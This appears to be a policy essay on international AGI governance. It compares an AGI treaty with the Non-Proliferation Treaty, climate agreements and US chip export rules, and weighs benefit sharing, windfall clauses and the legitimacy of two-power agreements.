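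### Why the 2026 review conference failed

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on May 22, 2026, without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the biggest obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. Other delegations wanted the text to mention the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

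Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022, and that review conferences shouldn't focus on such issues. This seems right about the immediate cause, but the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said there were difficulties with more than one section. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they were quarreling about almost everything else. The draft also lost a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Even if Iran and the United States had compromised, the states without nuclear weapons would have gotten little more than a call for "constructive dialogue".

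The treaty remains in force, and most members still support it. Its history suggests that a privileged group will probably keep a promise to restrain itself only as far as it suits the group, unless the promise has deadlines and a penalty for breaking it.

### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Military and civilian uses are much easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent, so an inspector can learn a lot from a sample. No such measurement distinguishes an AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software to fix them from one that finds them to attack the hospital. Ghana could therefore give up bombs under the NPT and keep the option of nuclear electricity. A treaty against AGI would require Ghana to give up the civilian technology as well, which is a bigger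 sacrifice and calls for more in return, such as a share of the benefits.

An unequal rule is harder to defend for AGI than it was for nuclear weapons. By 1968 the five nuclear-weapon states already had their bombs, and an equal rule would have required them to dismantle thousands of weapons while trusting their enemies to do the same. By most definitions, nobody has built AGI yet, so an equal rule would only require everyone to stop pursuing it. A treaty that let the leaders continue would also allow them to race each other. The NPT didn't end the nuclear arms race, and the number of warheads grew by more than half between 1968 and the mid-1980s.

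AI is also easier to copy, so an AI version of Article I would have to bar the permitted states from publishing dangerous weights, as well as from giving them to a particular country. China's leading companies would then have to give up much of their current business strategy.

The nuclear analogy works best for compute. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make and come from few suppliers, so inspectors could count them. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. A compute threshold that would stop a dangerous project in 2027 might miss one in 2030. An AI treaty would therefore need frequent revision, and the NPT is a poor model for this because a single nuclear-weapon state can block any amendment.

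### Being first and being safe

The cut-off date in Article IX is an example of grandfathering, which lets those who already do something continue but forbids newcomers to start. Governments often do this because it is practical. A new building code may exempt old houses because rebuilding them would be expensive and their owners had followed the rules of the time. But grandfathering can also reward those who caused a problem. If a government shares out fishing quotas by past catches, the boats that did most to deplete the fish stocks get the largest quotas.

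The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had tested a weapon before January 1967, but the date of a country's first test was a poor guide to how safely it handled its weapons. In January 1966, an American bomber collided with a tanker plane and dropped four hydrogen bombs in and around the Spanish village of Palomares. Two of them scattered plutonium over the countryside. That October, during the Cultural Revolution, China tested a missile by firing it across its own territory with a live nuclear warhead. Both countries met the deadline, so the treaty did not require them to accept inspections. It did require inspections of Canada, which had taken part in the wartime project to build the first atomic bomb and then chose not to build its own.

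Being first may even be evidence of carelessness. In the simple race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a team can win by taking fewer precautions than a more capable rival, so a competition to reach AGI may favor less careful teams. Those who have been at the frontier longest do have the advantage of experience, since they have seen more failures and may have learned from them. A treaty could therefore require every applicant to show a record of safe operation, though newcomers would need a way to build that record with less dangerous systems.

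Expecting a cut-off can also make countries hurry. Weiss thinks India's supporters of the bomb pressed for tests in the 1990s partly because they feared a treaty banning all nuclear tests would soon make testing politically impossible. If governments expected an AGI treaty to exempt any country that had a frontier laboratory on the day of signing, India and Saudi Arabia would have a strong reason to build one quickly. The NPT avoided this problem by using a cut-off date that had already passed.

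### Climate law

International environmental law also treats states unequally, but in favor of latecomers. In the 1992 climate convention, governments adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all countries have a duty to protect the climate and rich ones should take the lead. Rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to solve it. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol therefore set binding emission limits for industrialized countries and none for developing ones.

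Applied to AI, the principle would reverse the NPT's arrangement. The United States and China create most of the danger and have most of the money and expertise, so they would have to slow down first and pay for inspections. Rwanda's obligations would begin later or cost it less.

Differentiated responsibilities make sense for deciding who pays and who stops first, but anyone who trains a dangerous system should meet the same safety standard. A ton of carbon dioxide does very little damage, whichever country emits it, while a single careless AGI project might do enormous damage. It would therefore be reckless to give poor countries a ten-year exemption from safety rules.

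Fixed categories have also caused trouble in climate law. China had no binding limit under Kyoto even after it became the world's largest emitter in the mid-2000s. The US Senate had objected to such exemptions in advance, by 95 votes to 0, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced those categories with plans that every country submits for itself.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, handled unequal treatment better. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the chemicals it restricted, but only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year. The exception was temporary and depended on a number anyone could check. Every UN member state eventually joined.

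### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that divided the world into tiers for buying AI chips. Officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries.

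The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could import chips almost freely. The bottom tier consisted of about two dozen places, chiefly countries under American arms embargoes, which could expect to be refused them. It included China and Russia, but also Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had no prospect of a frontier AI program.

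All other countries were in the middle tier. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips in total from 2025 through 2027, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count toward the cap, so a university or hospital could still get a small cluster. Companies that met security standards could apply for much larger allowances. American cloud companies could also build data centers abroad, but had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

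No developing country was in the top tier. But the middle tier included Switzerland, Israel and Poland as well as India, Brazil and Kenya, so the rule didn't simply divide rich countries from poor ones. The department explained that the favored countries had measures against diversion and economies that could make good use of advanced AI. These considerations are relevant, but the department didn't publish a test that Poland or India could try to pass.

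The cap hardly mattered to the poorest countries, because 50,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, about a tenth of Rwanda's annual output. It mattered a great deal to India, because every middle-tier country had the same cap regardless of population. That allowed one chip for every eight people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India.

The cap also might not have prevented dangerous AI, although it would have kept India from competing with the leading American companies. Fifty thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak would deliver about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same rule treated the weights of closed models as sensitive if training them took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have trained a model above that threshold.

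The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. One reason it gave was that the rule would have offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

American rules have since gone back to naming particular countries and buyers. Since October 2023, exporters have needed licenses to ship advanced chips to more than 40 countries, including China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The November 2026 rule added Brazil, four Southeast Asian countries and foreign data centers with large Chinese customers. Most developing countries, including India and Kenya, have no national cap. They are better off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule, but less sure what to expect.

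China's experience shows how quickly American chip export policy can change. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By August it had agreed to allow them in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 for 25 percent. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, a Pakistani newspaper feature, Ahmad (2026) argues that controls that a single memo can rewrite are "leverage" and that no poorer country can plan a university or health system around them. Ahmad compares American AI exports to Atoms for Peace, arguing that countries only leased their nuclear expertise under that program. The comparison is good, but India's use of its Canadian reactor shows why suppliers wanted some control over what they sold.

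### Conditions for fair unequal rules

Driver licensing treats people unequally, allowing some to drive and forbidding others, but hardly anyone resents it. It prevents real danger, and the test is about driving. License holders have to obey traffic laws and can lose their licenses if they don't. Anyone who fails the test can practice and try again. These features suggest what an unequal rule between states would need in order to be fair.

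States have equal legal standing, so anyone who wants to restrict only some of them has to give a reason. The restriction must be necessary, meaning that it prevents a serious harm that an equal rule couldn't prevent without an unreasonable burden. The permitted and forbidden states must also differ in some way that affects the danger and that outsiders can check, such as how well they guard dangerous material. Otherwise, those who write the rule could favor whichever states they prefer.

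If danger is the only reason for the privilege, the states that have it must limit the danger they create, and they should lose it if they don't. A state that later meets the criteria must be able to get the same permission, because the reason for excluding it no longer applies. The rule should also expire unless member states renew it, because evidence about the danger may change and the privileged states have little incentive to reopen the question.

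| Condition | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Strong for stopping newcomers, weak for keeping existing arsenals | Some for preventing smuggling, weak for capping low-risk countries |
| Neutral criteria | No, only a date | Relevant aims, but no published test |
| Duties on the privileged | Disarmament talks, with no deadline or penalty | Security and location rules for companies, no limit on AI development |
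| A way in | None in practice | Larger allowances, but no set route to the top tier |
| End date | After 25 years, until members dropped it in 1995 | None for the tiers |

The NPT does badly on every condition except necessity, which it meets only in part. That doesn't mean Brazil should leave, because a country can have good reason to keep an unfair bargain if the alternative is a nuclear-armed neighbor, and it can demand better terms while it stays. The argument that the treaty left most of its members safer is a better defense of it than the argument that it is fair.

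The Diffusion Rule is harder to defend. It was more flexible than the NPT and restricted sales without forbidding anyone to do research, but Brazil would have gotten no assurance in return that American companies would develop AI more carefully. A fairer version would have published its security criteria, let any country or data center that met them into the top tier, and adjusted the caps for population. The current rules have a similar fault. Exempting data centers with an American parent company makes some sense, since American courts can punish the parent if chips go missing. But a Brazilian-owned data center that accepted the same inspections and penalties should be able to get the same exemption.

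A treaty that reserved AGI for the United States and China would be harder to justify than the NPT, because an equal halt is still possible and being first is little evidence of being safest. If some governments must continue, permission should depend on security, control over the systems and openness to inspection, with the same test for everyone. (An equal cap on compute for every state, which people in India have proposed, would avoid the need to choose.) Very few countries could pass the test at first, so the result might look much like a treaty that reserved AGI for a few states. But India would know what it had to do to qualify, and an American company that failed an inspection would have to stop.

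An emergency might leave no time to agree on any of this. If Washington and Beijing would quickly sign only a treaty that exempted their own laboratories, other countries might reasonably accept it for two or three years to prevent something worse. They should insist that it expire automatically, since the states that agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely in 1995 are still waiting for the disarmament they were promised.

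## Whether a share of the benefits can replace the right to build

Some people who want to keep AGI development in a few states would compensate the others for staying out. Brazil, for example, would give up AGI research, and in return the states that continued would give it money, chips or the use of their AI systems. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar offer, which suppliers honored more fully for ordinary reactors than for the most sensitive technology.

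The case for accepting the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. A country wants AGI for what it would bring, such as medicines, income and safety from attack.
2. The states that build AGI could provide these things more cheaply and safely than if every country built its own.
3. They would keep a promise to do so.
4. Therefore a country that accepted the promise would lose nothing important by giving up AGI research.

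Premise 2 is plausible for medicines but much less so for safety from attack, and premise 3 is doubtful for almost everything.

### What others can already claim

To judge whether Brazil is getting a good deal, we need to know what it could claim without giving anything in return. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, whoever invents it. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share those benefits. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. During that time, women and babies died in births that forceps might have made safer.

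Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for sharing AI's benefits. One is that every invention builds on knowledge from all over the world. They argue that AI companies owe something in return because they use centuries-old logic, publicly funded infrastructure, and data and labor from many countries. The other arguments appeal to human rights, the good that sharing would do with little sacrifice, the unfairness of letting birthplace decide people's prospects, and the injustice of global economic rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than everyone else, but not that inventors may keep everything. They don't say how much each person should get.

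If developing countries are already owed a share of AGI's benefits or compensation for its risks, some of what the frontier states offer isn't payment for giving up research. A debtor can't ask for a favor in return for repaying a loan. Suppose Washington sent Malawi $50 million a year. The money could be Malawi's share of a technology that people everywhere helped to create, compensation for the risk of an AI disaster, or the price of giving up AGI research. The same dollars can't cover all three, so a fair agreement would have to pay Malawi more than it could claim without signing.

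### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, covers three things a country could receive: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

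Resources include chips, data, training methods and skilled people. Several governments could jointly pay for computing power, much as European states fund the physics laboratory CERN, and give researchers in poorer countries time on it. This serves self-determination best, because those researchers could build what their own countries need. But one resource is of little use without the others. A data center needs engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

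Sharing access means making existing systems cheaper or easier to use. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. OpenAI could charge less in Malawi, as streaming services already do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. The main aim of sharing access is economic growth, since a clinic or a business can use AI even if no one in the country develops it.

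Money also supports growth, and it is the most flexible form of benefit because a government can spend it on AI or on roads. Frontier states could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to poorer countries. The fund's income would rise with the companies' profits, and so presumably with the disruption AI caused.

Any of these benefits can promote international cooperation if recipients must accept safety rules in return. Giving up AGI research altogether would be an extreme version of such a condition.

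### Self-determination against safety

The benefits that most increase a country's independence also spread dangerous capability the most. If the United States gave Indonesia 50,000 H100s for giving up AGI research, Indonesia could break the agreement by using them to train a powerful model of its own. The United States could instead keep the chips in an American cloud, check what Indonesians ran on them and stop any large training run. But Dennis and colleagues recognize that outside controls like these undermine the self-determination that sharing resources is supposed to promote.

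Cash for poor families in Java wouldn't spread any AI capability or make Indonesia less dependent on foreign AI. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis acknowledge that sharing money may not address concerns about self-determination.

Access to a hosted model is a compromise, because the company hosting it can add safeguards and cut off anyone who misuses it. Justen argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that the power to revoke access would help the United States share frontier AI while keeping its lead. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a policy paper for the G7, treats the same power as a danger to recipients and recommends binding access rights, clauses guaranteeing continued service, and shared or jointly governed infrastructure.

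It's difficult to satisfy both sides. Washington can stop a government from misusing a model only if it can withdraw the model, but then the recipient has to stay on good terms with Washington. A sensible agreement might guarantee access to the models that hospitals and tax offices need, and let Washington revoke access to the most dangerous systems.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from an Oxford-based group, tries to combine sharing with safety. It proposes redistributing economic gains, transferring technology along with training, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A companion article, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), suggests some mechanisms. Governments could offer datasets and models as public infrastructure, as India did with its digital payment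 system. Companies could put patents into a common pool, an approach that has helped make medicines more widely available. Countries with a common need, such as computing power or a reliable electricity grid, could form coalitions across the usual political blocs.

Sharing technology works well for resources that are useful but not dangerous. Recordings of spoken Hausa, for example, help a Nigerian developer without helping a terrorist. It is much less clear what to do about a large cluster of chips or a model that finds software flaws, because transferring these conflicts with preventing their spread. Somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. If the frontier states decided alone, they could classify as dangerous anything that would help others compete with them.

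### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues describe five difficulties that affect every kind of benefit sharing. The first is that it may be redundant, because markets already spread AI quickly. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Processing a million tokens (pieces of words) of input and producing a million of output with a leading Claude model then cost $18, about 9 percent of monthly economic output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. If prices have fallen 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same performance would cost about 14 cents now.

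A country would therefore be foolish to give up AGI research for something it could soon buy for a few cents. It should ask for things the market won't provide, such as access to models that companies keep from the public.

Benefit sharing may also be unworkable, because those who would have to pay have little reason to. Rich countries have long had a target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded it. Companies would also have to give up profits their shareholders expect.

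Sharing can also increase the danger from AI, by giving powerful models to people who misuse them or by creating more competitors. If a leading state shared its technology with a rival that was too far behind to race, the rival might decide it now had a chance of winning.

Geopolitics limits what frontier states will share, particularly when AI matters most to their security. They may subsidize a farming app but refuse to share a system that could win a war. A country that gave up AGI research might therefore be denied the most valuable benefits.

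Finally, frontier states could use benefits to coerce the countries that receive them. Dennis and colleagues worry that frontier states might restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Brazil could import advanced chips without an American license until November 2026. If the United States now offered to drop the license requirement in return for a promise not to pursue AGI, Brazil would be making a concession to regain access it used to have.

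### Whether sharing strengthens the sharer

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit sharing to reinforce American and Chinese dominance unless other countries change how it develops. They compare it to foreign aid, which great powers use to win friends. They also note that developing countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. Similarly, poorer countries remain far behind in using space technology, although governments promised that space exploration would benefit all humankind.

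A selfish motive doesn't necessarily make help harmful, though. Justen's model is the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, partly to gain allies and customers. France, one of the largest recipients, withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave. The aid had helped restore an economy strong enough for France to defy the United States.

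France kept the factories and railways that the Marshall Plan helped pay for, whatever it did afterward, while a country can lose a subsidized AI subscription if the giver stops renewing it. Benefits that build up a country's own engineers, power grid and data centers are therefore much less likely to entrench the giver's dominance than benefits the giver has to renew every month.

Wiaterek and Snoeij want countries with bargaining power to demand better terms. They suggest India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. India could ask for equipment and training as well as cheap access, including on behalf of smaller countries. But it might prefer to get a good deal for itself.

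### What a 1 percent levy would pay

To illustrate with round figures, suppose AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profits and paid a 1 percent levy, shared equally among a population of 4 billion in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The levy would raise $10 billion a year, or $2.50 a person, which would pay for less than four days of ChatGPT Plus at the 2025 price.

Governments could do more by pooling the money. Universal access to electricity in Africa would cost an estimated $25 billion a year, and $10 billion would cover 40 percent of that.

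Larger profits or a higher rate would make a big difference:

| Annual AI profits | Levy | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $2.50 |
| $1 trillion | 10% | $25 |
| $10 trillion | 1% | $25 |
| $10 trillion | 10% | $250 |

The last case would change many families' lives, because each person would get more than a fifth of $1,145, the upper limit on average income for a low-income country in early 2025.

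The same levy could be a bargain for one country and a bad deal for another. Rwanda would get about $35 million a year for giving up an AGI project it can't afford. India would get about $3.5 billion. But suppose a national program gave India a 5 percent chance of earning the whole $1 trillion a year. Ignoring the program's cost, that chance would be worth $50 billion a year on average, and the levy would have to be about 14 percent for India's share to match it.

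Paying India extra for its better prospects would also create a bad incentive. Justen warns that rewarding countries for slowing down could encourage them to speed up first to gain bargaining power. If India got $50 billion for closing a serious AGI program and Indonesia got almost nothing for not having one, Indonesia would have a good reason to start one. Equal payments per person avoid this, but they may not persuade the countries whose agreement matters most.

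### Promises made before AGI

A promise of even a generous share of the benefits is worth little if the state that made it can break it. A state with AGI might have new weapons, enormous wealth and no need for anything other countries sell. By then, a country that had given up its research would probably be too far behind to resume it usefully.

Ukraine made a comparable exchange in 1994, when it agreed to hand over the roughly 1,900 Soviet strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow still controlled the launch codes. In return, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and promised, with the United States and Britain, to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine got the fuel, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

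The best time to agree on sharing is probably before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical binding agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect each other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would no longer have a reason to share.

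A government will prefer a guaranteed share of the world's resources to a gamble with the same expected share if each extra bit of wealth matters less to it than the one before. For example, if it values a share at the square root of its size, a certain 20 percent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × √1 = 0.2. A certain 4 percent would be worth as much as that gamble, because √0.04 is also 0.2.

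The argument for accepting a guaranteed share is convincing for income but much less so for power. A government with 20 percent of the world's military power may be at the mercy of one with 80 percent. If it thinks only a majority would make it safe, a guaranteed 20 percent is worth nothing to it, and gambling on a majority is better.

The argument also doesn't give either superpower a reason to pay Rwanda. The United States might share with China as insurance against a Chinese victory, but Rwanda is too unlikely to win for anyone to need the same insurance against it. Rwanda's advantage is that an early promise costs little. A company with a one-in-ten chance of enormous profits will pay, on average, a tenth of what it pledges from them.

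*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit now to donating a significant part of any profits so large that they could come only from economically transformative breakthroughs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models how such a pledge would affect a race between companies. They would compete for a smaller prize, since the winner would have to give some of it away. A company would mind this less the more it shared the values of the causes that got the money.

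Sharing the prize with the loser could make a race much safer. In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with an enmity of 1, meaning each values a rival's success no more than a disaster, have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster when μ is 1. If each team promised the loser a third of the prize, the loser of a race that ended safely would get half as much as the winner. Enmity would then fall to 0.5, and the risk in the model would fall to zero. But this works only if both teams believe the promise.

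### What could enforce a promise

Companies would have a huge incentive to escape a windfall clause. In the 2020 critique *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher imagines a company that signs the clause and makes $11 trillion in a year. It could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of the clause for that year alone. Even if the levy were only 1 percent, such a company would gain $110 billion a year from a loophole.

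*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* finds no satisfactory legal remedy if a developer breaks the clause, so going to court might not help. If a judge awarded only what the promise seemed worth at signing, when enormous profits looked unlikely, the company could pay that small sum and keep the rest.

OpenAI's history is a warning that a company can change its promise to share future profits. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, about a quarter of which went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit may still become very rich, but OpenAI removed the cap before it had made a profit.

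Justen suggests that states could make their promises to each other more credible through international inspectors, agreed penalties and small steps that either side can reverse. For example, a country could pause its AGI research but keep its laboratories, and resume if the payments stopped. The payer could also put money in escrow with a neutral party, which would hand it to the country if the payer broke the agreement. But Justen admits that all of these may fail if one state comes close to a decisive advantage, since it could then break its promises with few consequences.

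An advance promise to share benefits can work when whoever makes it will keep needing something in return, as with influenza vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under rules that governments adopted in 2011, vaccine makers that receive such samples sign contracts with the World Health Organization, typically promising it about a tenth of the vaccine they make in a flu pandemic. Flu keeps changing, so the companies will need new samples and have a reason to keep their word. The contracts didn't cover Covid-19 vaccines, which poor countries waited much longer than rich ones to get.

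The owner of AGI might never need anything from Indonesia again, so Indonesia would be safer getting most of its compensation before AGI exists. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* recommends spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI in advance, partly because this makes extreme inequality less likely. Power stations, trained engineers and computers on Indonesian soil are hard to take back. Shares in AI companies are less secure because the companies' home government could freeze them, as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

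If Indonesia received the power stations in advance, it could keep them and resume its research. The two sides could instead make smaller exchanges over several years, but this would work only while each still needed the other.

A share of control would protect Indonesia better than a promise of money. Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance between the giver and the recipient. Power sharing could, for example, give Indonesia a veto over whether the United States deployed its most advanced systems. If the veto worked, Indonesia could use it before AGI made the United States strong enough to ignore everyone else. Frontier states would be much more reluctant to grant a veto than to give a few billion dollars.

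### What compensation can replace

Compensation can make up for lost income fairly well, because a large enough levy could replace the wages of people who lost their jobs to AGI. It can also replace most services, such as medical advice.

It is much harder to compensate a country for losing control. An annual payment from Washington would leave Rwanda dependent on money that Washington could withdraw. A secure endowment would be better, but it wouldn't give Rwandans any influence over how AGI changed their lives.

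Money can't replace standing either, meaning a country's position as an equal among those who decide. By the early 1960s, phosphate mining had ruined much of the Pacific island of Nauru, which Australia administered. Australia offered to resettle the islanders on Curtis Island, off Queensland, with new homes and Australian citizenship. They refused in 1964, largely because they would no longer have been a self-governing people, and Nauru became independent four years later. A country might similarly reject permanent exclusion from AGI research, even if the payments would make its people richer.

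Security is the hardest loss to compensate for. A frontier state could share defensive software or promise protection, but the country would then depend on that state's goodwill in a crisis. Money can't buy an adequate defense if only AGI would provide one and nobody will sell it.

Rwanda has no realistic prospect of building AGI soon, so giving up the right to build it for a well-funded share of the benefits could still be a good deal if much of the payment came early and the agreement expired after a few years. India would be giving up much more, and could reasonably accept money for lost income while insisting that the United States and China either stop their own AGI research or share control of it.

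## Consent and representation in making the rules

India can bargain for something in return for giving up AGI research only if other countries seek its agreement. The United States and China could instead agree on limits between themselves and present them to other countries as already decided.

The Cold War superpowers did something similar in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw nuclear missiles from Cuba. In return, President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey. Neither man consulted the Cuban or Turkish government. The deal may have prevented a nuclear war, and few people now regret it. But Fidel Castro was furious at his exclusion and refused to admit the UN inspectors Khrushchev had promised, so the US Navy had to check the missiles at sea, on the decks of the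 Soviet ships taking them home.

### Three tests of legitimacy

Rules are legitimate if their makers have a right to make them, not just the power to enforce them. Theorists disagree about where that right comes from.

International lawyers usually start from consent. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't agreed to them. This protects weak countries from bargains between strong ones. But a dictator can consent for people who never chose him, and a poor government may sign because it fears offending a creditor. If a rule needs everyone's consent, a single government can also block something the rest of the world needs.

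Another test is whether everyone affected by a decision has a voice in it. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Robert Goodin has pointed out that almost any decision could affect almost anyone, so a strict version of this test would give everyone a say in everything. This is less of a problem for AGI than for most policies, because AGI could change life everywhere. Under this test, rule-makers would have to hear and answer Malawi's objections, but Malawi could not veto their decision.

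One can also judge rules by their results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued, roughly, that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgment. Patients follow a doctor's advice for this reason, without voting on it. But patients can ask about a doctor's record, and nobody has a record of governing AGI. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) want a global institution not only to do better than the feasible alternatives but also to avoid serious injustice, let outsiders check its work and keep the consent of democratic states.

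### A two-power agreement that works

Suppose the United States and China agree in 2027, without consulting any other country, to stop training models above some compute threshold and to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept the same limit. For the next ten years there is no AI disaster, and ordinary AI keeps getting cheaper.

This agreement is legitimate and rather admirable if judged by its results, since everyone gained from it. But it fails the test of voice because Malawi's government never had a chance to argue that the threshold was too high or that hospitals needed more chips.

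Whether the agreement respects India's consent depends on how strictly consent is defined. Legally, it does, because India has signed nothing and may train whatever it likes, and nobody is obliged to sell it chips. But India can't buy the chips unless it accepts the limit. That pressure leaves it little freedom to refuse, and a test based only on signatures doesn't account for it.

If the two powers stopped their own training but kept selling chips to everyone, they would impose no rule on India. Malawians might still lose years of new medicines without being consulted. Yet it would be odd to require two states to get the world's permission to stop doing something dangerous. People have a much stronger claim to a say when a government wants to impose a risk or a restriction on them than when it wants to stop imposing a risk.

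Good results may matter more than consent or voice if the alternative is a catastrophe. But anyone can check beforehand whether India agreed and Malawi had a hearing, while the results are known only afterward. Two governments that promise good results in place of consent and voice are therefore asking other countries for a great deal of trust.

### What developing countries have asked for

The strongest claim comes from BRICS, a bloc of 11 countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In a July 2025 statement on AI governance, its leaders declared that all countries have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI", whatever their stage of economic development. They also supported a right to build AI research and technological autonomy, and called for cooperation to give countries access to "critical components", which presumably means chips.

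This goes further than a right of access, since it covers making AI as well as using it. It is less clear that the right covers AGI. The leaders discussed AGI in a separate paragraph, which doesn't mention a right. They wanted AGI research to be ethical and to speed up growth, especially in developing countries, and warned that AGI in the hands of a few could worsen inequality and create new kinds of dependence. A right to develop AI arguably includes AGI, which is a kind of AI, but the AGI paragraph was the obvious place to say so, and the drafters wrote about prudence there instead.

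The statement also has no legal force and covers only non-military AI, so it wouldn't help a government that wanted AGI for its defense. China signed it too, so it isn't purely a demand from excluded countries.

BRICS leaders met again in September 2026, in New Delhi, and adopted a 140-point declaration. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) reports that they committed to implementing the 2025 statement, which reaffirms the right to develop AI. In the other passages Mint quotes, the leaders ask for safeguards, wider access to AI resources and a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". They also call for more representation of developing countries in global decision-making, in the opening paragraphs reproduced in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026). ITWeb reports that President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa made a more specific proposal at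 the summit, for an international mechanism to evaluate AI scientifically and independently.

In February of the same year, governments issued a different New Delhi Declaration at the AI Impact Summit. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they recognized that affordable access to AI resources would be critical to "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". They claimed no right to that access, and the initiatives they mentioned are voluntary. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. Its generality is probably why 90 countries, including the United States and China, could endorse it. The United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Brazil nine months after it endorsed the hope that all countries would develop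 AI.

In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said there that all countries should get the chance to build and test AI themselves and to decide how they use it, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

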